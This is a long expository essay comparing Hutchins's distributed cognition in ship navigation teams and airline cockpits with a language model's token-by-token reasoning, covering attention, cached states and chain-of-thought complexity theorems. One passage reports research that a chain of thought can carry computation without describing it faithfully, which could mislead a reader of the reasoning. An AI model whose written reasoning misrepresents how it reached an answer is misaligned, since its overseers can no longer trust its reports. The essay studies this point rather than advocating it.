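# Distributed cognition in human teams as a model for a language model's token-by-token reasoning

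## What distributed cognition is, and how a language model reasons token by token

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, calculating and deciding as work that people, tools and written records do together. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, one of its principal developers, did fieldwork on the bridges of US Navy ships and in airline cockpits. The best-known case is a crew finding a ship's position near land. Sailors sight landmarks and read off their bearings, another sailor writes the bearings in a log, and another draws them as lines on a chart; the ship is where the lines cross. No sailor works out the position alone. Keller and Bazerman (1996), reviewing Hutchins's book in *Review Symposium*, point out that no one person follows the whole process at any moment.

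A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can arrive at an answer in a way that looks similar to distributed cognition in a team. It produces text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It often answers a hard question by writing out intermediate steps first, and each new token depends on the ones already there. Each token comes from a separate run of the same network. One run can do only so much work, so a long enough problem takes more than one run to solve.

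Nobody appears to have applied Hutchins's framework in detail to a language model's token-by-token reasoning. A comparison therefore has to draw on two literatures that developed separately, starting with the definitions used in each.

### Computation outside the head

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, proposed treating a navigation team as "a cognitive and computational system". He could do so because he defined computation broadly, as the creation, transformation and passing on of representational states. A representational state is a configuration of some medium that carries information for a task, such as a pencil line on a chart, a number spoken over a telephone, or something a sailor has in mind. Blomberg observes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that this definition covers both what happens inside people's heads and what happens between them.

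An example from Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, illustrates the definition. A navigator wants the ship's speed and has two positions on the chart, plotted three minutes apart. The navigator sets the points of a pair of dividers on the two positions, moves the dividers to a scale marked in yards, and reads off 1,500. Dropping the last two zeros gives the speed, 15 knots. This works because a knot is one nautical mile an hour and a nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and 100 yards is about a twentieth of a nautical mile, so the number of hundreds of yards travelled in three minutes gives the speed in knots. The distance passes through four states (a gap on paper, a gap between the divider points, a stretch of printed scale, and a number), and nobody has to divide distance by time.

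The shortcut fails for 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. The navigator then lays a straight edge across a printed sheet with three logarithmic scales, one each for distance, time and speed, and reads the speed where the edge crosses the speed scale. In the encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* (2001), Hutchins uses this case to separate the skill needed to use a tool from the computation a person achieves with it. Here the skill is lining up an edge and reading a mark, and the computation is a division. Hutchins blames many difficulties in cognitive science on confusing the two. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, because what one run of the network does may be quite different from what a thousand runs achieve.

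In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) make the choice of how large a system to study central to the approach. They use the term "unit of analysis" for the system whose inner workings a study sets out to explain. Traditional psychology uses the individual person as its unit. Hollan and colleagues accept that this is sometimes exactly right, but think the individual is too large or too small a unit for other phenomena. In their view, a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together, wherever those parts are. Most of the research has studied units larger than a person. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, for example, Hutchins attributes remembering to an airliner's cockpit as a whole.

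*Cognition, Distributed* draws on the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's picture of a single mind as a society of partly specialised agencies to conclude that one individual's cognition is also distributed. So nothing in the framework rules out applying it to the inside of a single computer program.

Hollan and colleagues offer distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition, not as a special kind of it. If they are right, calling a language model's reasoning "distributed cognition" is barely informative, because any reasoning would qualify. Blomberg notes that Hutchins has wavered on this, in places restricting the theory to a subset of systems, and cites a remark by the researchers Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi that the theory suits highly structured systems with some overall goal. To be useful, the description should explain something about how the model reached its answer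 that a description of one run of the network, or of the model in general, would miss.

### Three kinds of distribution

Hollan and colleagues name three ways in which a cognitive process can spread beyond one head at one moment:

- across the members of a group, as when several sailors each do part of a calculation;
- between inner and outer structure, as when a navigator's eye and hand work with a printed scale;
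- through time, so that "the products of earlier events can transform the nature of later events".

A language model's step-by-step reasoning would be a case of distribution through time. Hollan and colleagues were writing about people and their tools, so applying their scheme to a language model extends it. Distribution across a group has no obvious counterpart when one model works by itself, since the same network does every step. Whether the reasoning is also distributed between internal and external structure depends on whether the model's own text counts as outside the model.

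Hutchins's examples of distribution through time are mostly slow. The three-minute rule and the printed sheet of scales are solutions that earlier people found and left for later navigators. The cockpit case is quicker. The crew works out its landing speeds some 25 to 30 minutes before touchdown, when there is little else to do, and reads them off when they are busier. A language model may write and reuse an intermediate result within seconds. That does not seem to exclude it, because the definition sets no minimum interval. But the definition does require the earlier product to change the later event, and whether this happens in a language model needs checking.

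### How a model extends a text

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes how such a network is trained. Each connection in the network has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights are random when training starts. The network then predicts the next word in a large amount of existing text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones at every step.

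A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In a forward pass, the network takes all the text so far as input and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which components called attention heads pick out the earlier tokens that matter most for the prediction. A token step is one forward pass plus the choice of a token to add to the text. The lengthened text is then the input to the next step. A run is the whole sequence of steps, from the question to the end of the answer.

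Suppose the question is the navigator's: a ship covers 1,500 yards in 3 minutes, so what is its speed in knots? The model has written that 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour and is now turning yards per 3 minutes into yards per hour. Counting each word or number as one token (real models often split numbers up), some of its steps might go like this:

| The text so far ends with | The step adds |
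|---|---|
| 1,500 × 20 = | 30,000 |
| 1,500 × 20 = 30,000 | yards |
| 30,000 ÷ 2,000 = | 15 |

An earlier step had already multiplied 1,500 by 20 and left the result in the text, so the step that produced "15" only had to divide. Today's models could do a calculation this easy without writing anything down. The tokens a model writes on the way to an answer are its chain of thought.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop into one line:

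$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here S_k is the text after k steps, M is the operation that generates one more token from that text, and ⊕ appends the token to the end. S_k contains all the information available to step k + 1. In practice the computer also stores some of the network's internal results for each earlier token, called cached states or the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Levy and colleagues regard the cache as only a way to save computation, since the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

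Levy and colleagues also offer an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you first walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would presumably leave yourself intermediate results. You might do several calculations in your head and write down only the last, or use abbreviations only you understand, so a visitor reading the board could easily misunderstand your progress. They conclude that a chain of thought can carry a computation forward without describing it faithfully. Readers of Hutchins will recognize this from navigation, where a column of bearings in a log is indispensable to finding the ship's position but doesn't describe how anybody took them.

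### Whether the steps do the work

There is mathematical evidence that one forward pass cannot solve some problems, which is why token-by-token reasoning matters. Quanta Magazine reports that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers that must answer at once, without feeding any output back in. Such transformers cannot solve any problem outside a certain complexity class (a family of problems that need similar computing resources). Many mathematical problems probably lie outside it, even fairly simple ones such as solving linear equations. Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed intermediate steps, but a handful of steps adds little. The gain becomes substantial when the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the input.

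These results show what transformers can do in principle, with ideal weights. They do not show that a particular trained model used its own chain of thought on a particular question. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the written steps may be wrong and that later computation may ignore them. It suggests comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own reasoning, a correct chain of reasoning supplied by the experimenter, a slightly corrupted chain, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the corrupted chain changes the answer and the irrelevant text does not help, the answer depended on the content of the earlier tokens. Distribution through time requires this dependence, so experiments can settle whether a given run is a case of it.

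### Neighbouring work, and a project that runs the other way

Some recent work on language models comes close to comparing token-by-token reasoning with distributed cognition in teams. *Cognitive Workspace* (2025) cites Hutchins's navigation teams as an inspiration for designing better memory for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the text in the model's context to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge. It considers the bare model, the model plus the software around it, and the wider environment as possible units of analysis for a model's cognition, but does not include a run of token steps as a system in its own right.

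Hutchins has also taken an interest in these systems. In May 2024 he held a one-month writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. According to Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins*, he planned to study what goes on inside and outside a person and how the two interact, all together and with attention to culture. For the inside, he proposed replacing the classical model, in which thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rule, with an architecture based on generative AI. The talk announcement, Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, says that the combination is new, though none of its elements are.

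The replacement fits what Hutchins had argued before. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, he held that the classical vocabulary of symbols suits charts and logbooks very well, because it came from watching people use such things, but that it looks increasingly irrelevant to what happens inside a person. That left a need for another model of what happens inside. But the project uses ideas from AI to describe people. Its success would not establish that a run of token steps resembles a ship's crew, because that comparison uses the study of people to describe AI.

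### Cognitive system, cognizer, conscious subject

Whether a run of token steps is a cognitive system is a separate question from whether such a system must be, or contain, a cognizer. A cognitive system does a cognitive task by creating, transforming and passing on representational states. A cognizer is a single subject or agent to which a cognitive act belongs as its own. When a sailor reads a bearing, the reading is that sailor's act, but it is much less clear whose act finding the ship's position is. The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing Hutchins alongside Keller and Bazerman, thought that thinking belonged to the team, and that it made no sense for any sailor to say "I compute".

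Some people give different answers to the two questions. The philosopher Ronald Giere, as Blomberg reports, grants that the crew and its instruments make up a cognitive system, because together they produce knowledge of where the ship is. But he locates that knowledge in the head of the sailor who plots the chart, and perhaps one or two others. Blomberg suspects that the questions can't ultimately be separated, because the case for studying whole crews within cognitive science seems to require treating the crew as an agent in some sense. Language models make the second question harder. A crew contains people, so it includes cognizers whether or not the crew as a whole is one, but nobody can assume that a forward pass or a run is a cognizer.

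A theory could count a system as a cognizer without settling whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is something it is like to be that system. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the idea that characters in conversations with AI can have minds and psychological continuity, without addressing whether they are conscious. Blomberg makes a similar distinction for crews, arguing that defenders of distributed cognition cannot appeal to how things feel from the inside unless they are willing to say that a crew with its instruments has experiences.

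## How a ship's crew fixes a position and a cockpit remembers its speeds

To compare a run of token steps with a crew's work, we need to know that work in similar detail, including who passes which number to whom, in what medium, and what the next person does with it. Hutchins recorded these details for two jobs, finding a ship's position near land and slowing an airliner for landing.

### The fix cycle

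The crew of a US Navy ship plots its position the whole time the ship is under way. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain that one person usually does this alone. When the ship enters or leaves port, or sails anywhere else with little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. The team repeats a sequence of steps, the fix cycle:

1. A member of the team announces over a telephone circuit that it is time for a sighting.
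2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, point their alidades (telescopic sights) at landmarks that the team has already chosen. A bearing is a direction in degrees clockwise from north, and they read it off a scale that follows the ship's gyrocompass.
3. They report the bearings over the circuit to the recorder.
4. The recorder writes the numbers in the bearing log and repeats them aloud.
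5. The plotter, standing next to the recorder, uses a protractor-like tool, the hoey, to draw each bearing as a line on the chart.

About three minutes later they start again. Another sailor measures the water's depth at the same time, and the team occasionally compares its visual fixes with radar and other readings.

Hutchins himself, writing with Seifert, explains that two lines are enough to locate a ship, but a fix always consists of three. Blomberg, who admits to simplifying slightly, describes two bearing takers who sight one landmark each. In Bazerman's part of the symposium by Keller and Bazerman, the same two people sight three landmarks. Blomberg and Bazerman also differ on the size of the team. Blomberg counts about five people, while Bazerman counts up to ten, including the depth measurer and the supervising officers.

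None of these people needs to know much at the moment of the fix. A bearing taker has to match the name of a landmark to something on the shore, line up the sight, read the scale at the right instant, and report when nobody else is talking, but doesn't need to know where the ship is. As Seifert and Hutchins put it, a bearing may be no more than a string of three digits to the bearing taker. The recorder hears numbers and writes them down. The plotter turns the digits back into directions without looking through an alidade. Even the navigator, who knows the harbour and understands the whole process, works mainly by inspecting the chart and the logs.

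In a 1990 passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins describes each transformation as "a trivial task for the person who performs it". But the order matters, because the plotter cannot use a bearing until somebody has read it, and the three lines do not give a position until they are all on the same chart.

The media also differ in how long they hold information. A spoken bearing is gone at once, a gauge reading lasts until the next one replaces it, and the marks on the chart stay. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short summary of the navigation study, adds that the records do not explicitly name the person who did each task. A bearing can be traced to a role, but if two sailors have temporarily swapped jobs, only they know it.

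### One wrong bearing

A small example shows why the third line is worth the trouble. Put the ship at the origin of a grid marked in nautical miles, east first and north second, so that (5, 0) is five miles due east. There are landmarks at (0, 4), (3, 3) and (5, 0), and their correct bearings are 000, 045 and 090. If a landmark at (a, b) has the bearing θ, the ship must be somewhere on the line

$$(a - t\sin\theta,\; b - t\cos\theta), \qquad t \ge 0$$

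where t is the distance back from the landmark. The first line runs due south from (0, 4), the second runs south-west from (3, 3), and the third runs due west from (5, 0). All three pass through (0, 0), and that is the fix.

Now suppose a bearing taker reads the last one as 092. The third line swings round its landmark, and by the time it reaches the ship's longitude it is too far north by

$$5 \times \tan 2^\circ \approx 0.17 \text{ miles}$$

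which is about 350 yards. The three lines now cross in three different places, at roughly (0, 0), (0, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.17). They form a triangle with two sides of about 0.17 miles and a third of about 0.24. On a chart at a scale of 1 to 20,000 the shorter sides would be some 16 millimetres long. Real fixes always leave a small triangle, because no reading is perfect, but a plotter would not take this one for ordinary imprecision.

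The error becomes visible only on the chart, and only because the team plotted one more line than it needed to fix the position. At the alidade, 092 looks as plausible as 090, and the recorder has no particular reason to doubt it. If the team had taken only the first and third bearings, the plotter would have seen two lines crossing at a single point, 350 yards from the ship.

The triangle alone does not show which bearing is wrong, since an error in any of the three could have produced it. Its size also depends on the distance to the landmarks. The same two-degree error on a landmark half a mile away would shift the line by only 35 yards and might well go unnoticed.

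### Who catches the mistakes

Every team Seifert and Hutchins observed did its job satisfactorily, but the teams made errors at surprisingly high rates. They caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so a good fix is weak evidence that every step went well.

To catch a mistake, a person must be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, and have some attention to spare. Sailors gain that knowledge as they advance through the jobs. They start with the simplest ones, gathering readings, and move up to the harder ones, processing those readings. Because the information travels in the same direction, whoever receives a wrong number has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins do not think anybody planned this arrangement.

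In a 1990 chapter on the same kind of team, Hutchins credits this overlap in knowledge with keeping the system going when one part fails, according to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*. Sailors also often helped with each other's tasks, so the actual division of labour looked very little like the official one, and an organisation chart would be a poor guide to where the team's computation takes place.

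People in different jobs also notice different kinds of error. Bearing takers know what the plotter will do with their numbers, but they often read off a number without thinking of it as a direction, and so miss mistakes they would otherwise recognise. Seifert and Hutchins attribute this partly to the gyrocompass display, which shows only a section of the scale. They suggest adding a picture of the full 360 degrees, so that a bearing taker who is looking east has reason to question a bearing of 190.

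One of their examples involves reasoning instead of reading. At 12:00 a ship was directly west of a harbour entrance, and somebody asked a novice how much farther west it should go to be back by 16:00. The novice measured the distance the ship covers in an hour and marked four of those lengths westward from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that the ship couldn't go that far and be back by 16:00. The right method is to start with the four hours, subtract the time needed to get home from the present position, and sail west for half of what remains. If home is one hour away, three hours remain, and the ship can go west for an hour and a half. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that the novice had started by solving a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place. Because the novice was working on the chart, the experienced sailor could see the mistake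 as it happened.

Checking takes up people who could be doing other work. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches. If the evaluator helped with the calculations, the crew might make fewer errors, but more of the remaining ones might go undetected. A heavy workload puts people under stress, so they make more mistakes and have less attention left to catch other people's.

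### Setting the speeds in an airliner

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, which change its shape and enlarge it. Each setting has its own minimum speed, which is a safe margin above the speed at which the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift. These minimums depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from one landing to the next. Extending everything early puts too much load on the flaps, so the manuals tell pilots to wait until they are near the minimum. The crew therefore needs accurate speeds while it is busy with other things.

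In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 look up and mark their speeds for landing. One pilot flies the aircraft, and the other handles the radio, the checklists and most of the preparation. In his example, the weight gauge reads 121,600 pounds. The second pilot takes a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, opens it to the 122,000-pound card and puts it where both pilots can see it. The second pilot also reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to 227 knots, the minimum speed with slats and flaps in; 177, with the slats out; 152, with the flaps at 15 degrees as well; and 128, the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.

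The pilots find the right speeds by matching the aircraft's weight to the weight printed on a card that also lists those speeds, so neither pilot calculates anything in the usual sense.

Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and the needle moves back round the dial. As it approaches a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next setting, and the other pilot moves a handle to the label with that name. The airline probably divided the work this way so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, but it also gives the crew an extra check, because the other pilot can confirm that the speed is right for the setting before moving the handle.

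By this stage the same speeds exist in several media:

| Medium | How long the speeds last | Copies and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed card | The printed values hold for the life of the aircraft; the booklet stays open at the chosen page for the rest of the flight | One card in view of both pilots, with tables in the operating manual as a backup |
| Speech | Gone as soon as the pilot has spoken | The flying pilot repeats the numbers, so the other can check them |
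| Speed bugs | This approach only, but interruptions hardly affect them | One set on each pilot's dial |
| Pilots' memories | Unknown, and open to interference from other tasks | Two pilots, who can refresh their memories from any of the other copies |

The crew can have seven copies of the speeds, counting the repetition and both pilots' memories. These copies protect the crew well against a slip in copying. Slips are likely when a pilot reads the card, and Hutchins says that swapping digits is probably the most frequent one. A speed bug set in the wrong place would then not match the card, and perhaps not the other pilot's dial. Before landing, the crew has to compare all of these as part of a checklist.

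Seven copies are less help if the pilot opened the booklet at the wrong page, because they all come from that page and will agree. But the card also shows the weight, and it usually sits a few inches below the weight gauge, so either pilot can compare the two weights at any time. The pilots' general sense of what speeds are normal for such an aircraft also helps. The bugs alone would not allow the weight check, because nobody can tell from a pointer at 227 which weight it was meant for. As Hutchins notes, the open card records an earlier decision as well as its result.

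### Why the bugs do not help the pilots remember

Without speed bugs, a pilot would have to remember the number 227, read the needle's position on the scale, and compare the two. With them, the pilot looks to see whether the needle is close to a pointer. Aviation researchers commonly call the bugs memory aids, but Hutchins thinks this is a mistake, because they remove the need to remember 227 without improving the pilot's memory for it.

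Hutchins explains this with the concept of a functional system, which he takes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. A functional system is the set of structures, some inside people and some outside, that come together to do one task. Pilots can match the wing to the speed with or without bugs, but adding the bugs creates a different functional system, in which the pilot judges distance instead of relying on recall. Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers, rather than that the bugs improve the pilot's memory, because the improvement belongs to the whole rearranged system. He uses "memory" to mean that the system creates a representational state, keeps it, and uses it to organise what happens later.

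The pilots still have to remember what each bug stands for. The dial has no permanent labels for wing settings, so a pilot has to see the space between two bugs as the region where a particular setting belongs.

A fifth bug works in much the same way. It is orange, pilots call it the salmon bug, and it marks the target speed on the final approach. The second pilot must speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots off. The base of the bug covers about ten knots of the scale, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting. Pilots found this use themselves; nobody had designed the base for it. An engineer who had written the specifications for the equivalent dial on Boeing's 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they did not mention the base's width. The draughtsmen had made it fit between the ten-knot marks so that it would never hide more than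 one of them.

Hutchins describes convincingly what a pilot does when the needle nears a bug, but his claim that adding bugs doesn't alter the pilots' memories is less convincing, because he also grants that hearing, reading and setting the speeds may help the pilots remember them. He had no measurements of this, and says that without more evidence nobody can know how good those memories are or how long they last. A simulator study could easily test this by covering the dials and the card halfway through the approach and asking the pilots for the speeds.

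### When the gyrocompass failed

The fix cycle relies heavily on the gyrocompass, which points to true north however the ship turns, so a bearing taker can read a true bearing straight off the scale. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes what a navigation team did when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as a large ship was entering harbour.

Without a gyrocompass, a bearing taker can still measure the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark, the relative bearing. Somebody must then add the direction in which the ship is heading. A magnetic compass supplies that, but it needs two corrections: deviation, the error caused by the ship's own metal, and variation, the difference between magnetic and true north in that part of the world. With easterly corrections counted as positive, the sum is

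$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

The landmark at (3, 3) has a true bearing of 045. With a compass heading of 020, a deviation of 3 degrees east and a variation of 12 degrees east, the bearing taker will read 010, since 10 + 20 + 3 + 12 = 45. Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix takes nine, and the team has three minutes to do these and all its other work.

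As long as the ship holds its heading, the last three terms are the same for every landmark. Adding them first gives 35, and each bearing then needs only one more addition, so the total falls from nine additions to five. Doing the sums in this order also makes the work easier to split, because one person can keep that sum up to date while another adds the relative bearings.

Hutchins describes how the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of calculating and sharing the work before settling into a stable new arrangement. In hindsight, it looked like something a good designer would have produced. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of cognitive labour arose without any, as individual sailors adapted to what seemed to need doing at their own posts. Bazerman also remarks on how quickly the improvised procedures became regular ones.

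Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did. This need only mean that the crew was sharing the work efficiently before anyone on the bridge could have described the arrangement. The evidence for the arrangement is better than the evidence that nobody had noticed it, because recordings can show who added which numbers and what people said about it, but not whether a sailor saw the pattern early and kept quiet.

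It was also a single incident. Another team might have settled on a bad arrangement, or found none before the ship ran out of room, and we can't judge from one success how likely that is. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins reports that he later returned to his video records of ship navigation to study how teams adapt to disturbances. By then he hypothesized that part of their resilience comes from how navigators use their bodies, which a description in terms of numbers and charts leaves out.

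### What kind of evidence this is

These are ethnographic studies, in which a researcher spends a long time watching people do their ordinary work. Hutchins was well placed to do this because he was a civilian scientist at a Navy research laboratory in San Diego and had navigated racing yachts. He says in *Cognition in the Wild* that the project began almost by accident in November 1980, when he went up to a ship's bridge for fresh air after most of a week among the boilers and started watching the navigators. The main study started in 1984, and he says in *Navigating US Navy Ships* that he went to sea on a series of ships for it. Seifert and Hutchins specify that they watched real operations, not simulations. They made extensive audio recordings aboard two ships and recorded audio and video aboard another. The conversations in *Cognition in the Wild* are transcripts with the names changed.

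Hutchins calls the cockpit study a somewhat stylised account. It gives no extended examples from real flights, because he did not see how to make them intelligible to people who do not fly. He based it on an airline's operations manual, recordings of crews in simulators, interviews, and over 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. He also holds a commercial pilot's certificate. So he probably has the procedure right, but a reader cannot check it against any particular landing.

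Hutchins's observations also don't show how reliable the procedure is. He never saw a crew fail to set its speeds, but if he watched 100 landings, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the usual rule of thumb for a 95 percent confidence limit (three divided by the number of trials). No airline would accept that rate for a mistake that can kill everyone on board. Hutchins notes that crews do sometimes miss such items, and that the results sometimes make the news.

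Neither study compares similar crews with and without a particular tool. The gyrocompass failure comes closest, but it wasn't a planned experiment. Hutchins did test some ideas about group communication by simulating communities of small neural networks, and he was surprised to find that more communication is not always better. The simulations were controlled, but they don't show whether the result holds for sailors.

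The most pointed criticism is of the theory, not the fieldwork. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires the description of navigation and doubts that anyone who could not navigate could have written it. But Button thinks *Cognition in the Wild* is really two books, an ethnography and a set of exhortations to cognitive science, and that removing the exhortations would leave the account of the navigators' work no less cogent. Sociologists already had their own explanations of how people coordinate their work, and Button asks what calling a team a computational machine adds.

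That is a fair question for much of the fix cycle. One can explain who reads what to whom, and why there are three lines, without using the word "cognition". The speed bugs are harder to explain this way, because Hutchins's point about them depends on the difference between remembering a number and judging a distance. An account that left out what the pilots have to remember would lose that point.

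## What one token step passes to the next

For Hutchins, a cockpit remembers its landing speeds because the crew creates, keeps, and later uses a record of them. Each token step also leaves two things for later steps to use. These are the token it adds to the text and the cached states, which are the key and value vectors that the network computes for each token and the computer stores. Cached states hold far more information than a token does, but only new tokens let a model reason for longer than a single pass through its network allows.

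Levy and colleagues' formula for a run does not show this difference, because it represents the whole forward pass, including cached states, as a single operation that takes in text and outputs a token.

### How a later step reads an earlier one

A transformer is a stack of layers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, as its running example. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that depends on the token and its position in the text. Each layer then updates every vector. The top layer's vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

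Positions affect one another only through attention. In each layer, an attention head multiplies the vector at position i by three matrices of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where d is the length of a key, 64 in GPT-2 small. The weight α_ij is the share of attention that goes from position i to position j, and the shares add up to 1. The head's output o_i is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector at position i, and a smaller network then processes each position by itself.

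Suppose the text ends with "30,000 ÷ 2,000 =" and the model is about to write 15. In one head, the query at "=" might have a score of 3 with "30,000", 2 with "2,000", and 0 with both "÷" and "=". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1. So 68 percent of the head's output comes from the value at "30,000", 25 percent from the value at "2,000", and about 3 percent from the value at each symbol. These scores are invented, and a real head would also draw on the rest of the text.

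Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Pakniyat proves that adding a token therefore leaves every earlier vector in every layer unchanged, so the computer can store each key and value once and never revise it. For each new token, the network computes one query, key and value per head and reads the stored keys and values for earlier tokens.

The token itself reaches later steps by a different route. The forward pass at "=" produces a set of probabilities, and a separate procedure picks a token from them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward pass is deterministic even when the pick is random. When the pick is random, the cache up to "=" doesn't show which token was picked. That information reaches later steps only because the next pass receives the token as input at the bottom of the network.

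### Why new tokens add depth

For each token, GPT-2 small stores 18,432 numbers (a key and a value of 64 numbers each, for 12 heads in each of 12 layers), while the chosen token is one item from a vocabulary of 50,257. The chosen token is the narrower channel, but it makes long reasoning possible because of where the two channels enter the network.

Write h with a superscript ℓ for the vector that leaves layer ℓ, and L for the number of layers. The cached states and the token then carry information forward as follows:

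$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_{i+1}^{(0)} = E\big(\text{choose}(h_i^{(L)})\big)$$

F is the computation a layer performs, and E turns the chosen token and its position into a vector. On the left, information moves up one layer each time it moves between positions. A chain of operations that each need the previous result can therefore be at most L layers long, however many positions there are. On the right, information from layer L goes back in at layer 0 and can pass through all the layers again.

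Suppose a model with 12 layers has to do a calculation with 100 stages, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the model must answer at once, it can apply only 12 layers in sequence. Putting 100 dots after the question might help a little by making room for more work in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the sequence. The dots are known in advance, so the network can process all the positions at once, and every path from the question to the answer still has 12 layers. If the model instead chooses 100 tokens itself before answering, each choice can depend on the one before, and the limit rises to 101 × 12 = 1,212 layers, though a trained model may not make good use of them.

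Later positions cannot read the top layer's output through attention, because no further layer exists to make keys and values from it. That output affects later steps only by influencing which token comes next. A result from the layer below does enter the cache, but later positions can read it only in the top layer, when they have little computation left.

### What the theorems establish

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation for why chains of thought help. Without one, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do one after another. T intermediate steps raise that limit to T. This paper and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) use this idea to prove theorems about which problems a transformer can solve as the input length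 n grows while the number of layers stays the same.

| Intermediate steps | Merrill and Sabharwal (numerical precision grows with log n) | Li and colleagues (fixed precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Nothing outside L | Still nothing outside AC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones | All regular languages |
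| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P | Everything in P/poly |

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. TC⁰ also allows gates that output the majority value of their inputs. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is larger than P because it allows a different circuit for each input length. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise its strings by reading each one once.

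One of the problems in these papers is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. AC⁰ circuits cannot solve this for lists of every length, and theorists widely conjecture that TC⁰ circuits cannot either. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the new order after each instruction, so each step needs only the previous order and one instruction.

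Li and colleagues trained transformers on this problem and on two others that seem to require serial work, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Without a chain of thought, the transformers needed a great many layers or failed. With one, they succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. But a single-layer transformer needed no chain of thought to learn whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. This is expected, because parallel circuits with majority gates solve that problem easily.

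The general result of Merrill and Sabharwal is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate steps. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t(n). The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The squares come from attention, because there are about n + t(n) positions and each may have to read all earlier ones.

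The proof of the left-hand side uses both channels. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. In the transformer that imitates it, the chosen tokens record what the machine does, and attention finds the symbol that it last left at its current place on the tape. The difficulty is that attention takes averages, while a place on the tape is a sum of moves. If the machine is at cell 3, the average is 0.3 after 10 moves and 0.1 after 30, so the two visits to the same cell would not match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function they call the layer-norm hash:

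$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x, y, -x, -y)}{\lVert (x, y, -x, -y) \rVert}, \qquad \phi(x/i,\, 1/i) = \phi(x, 1)$$

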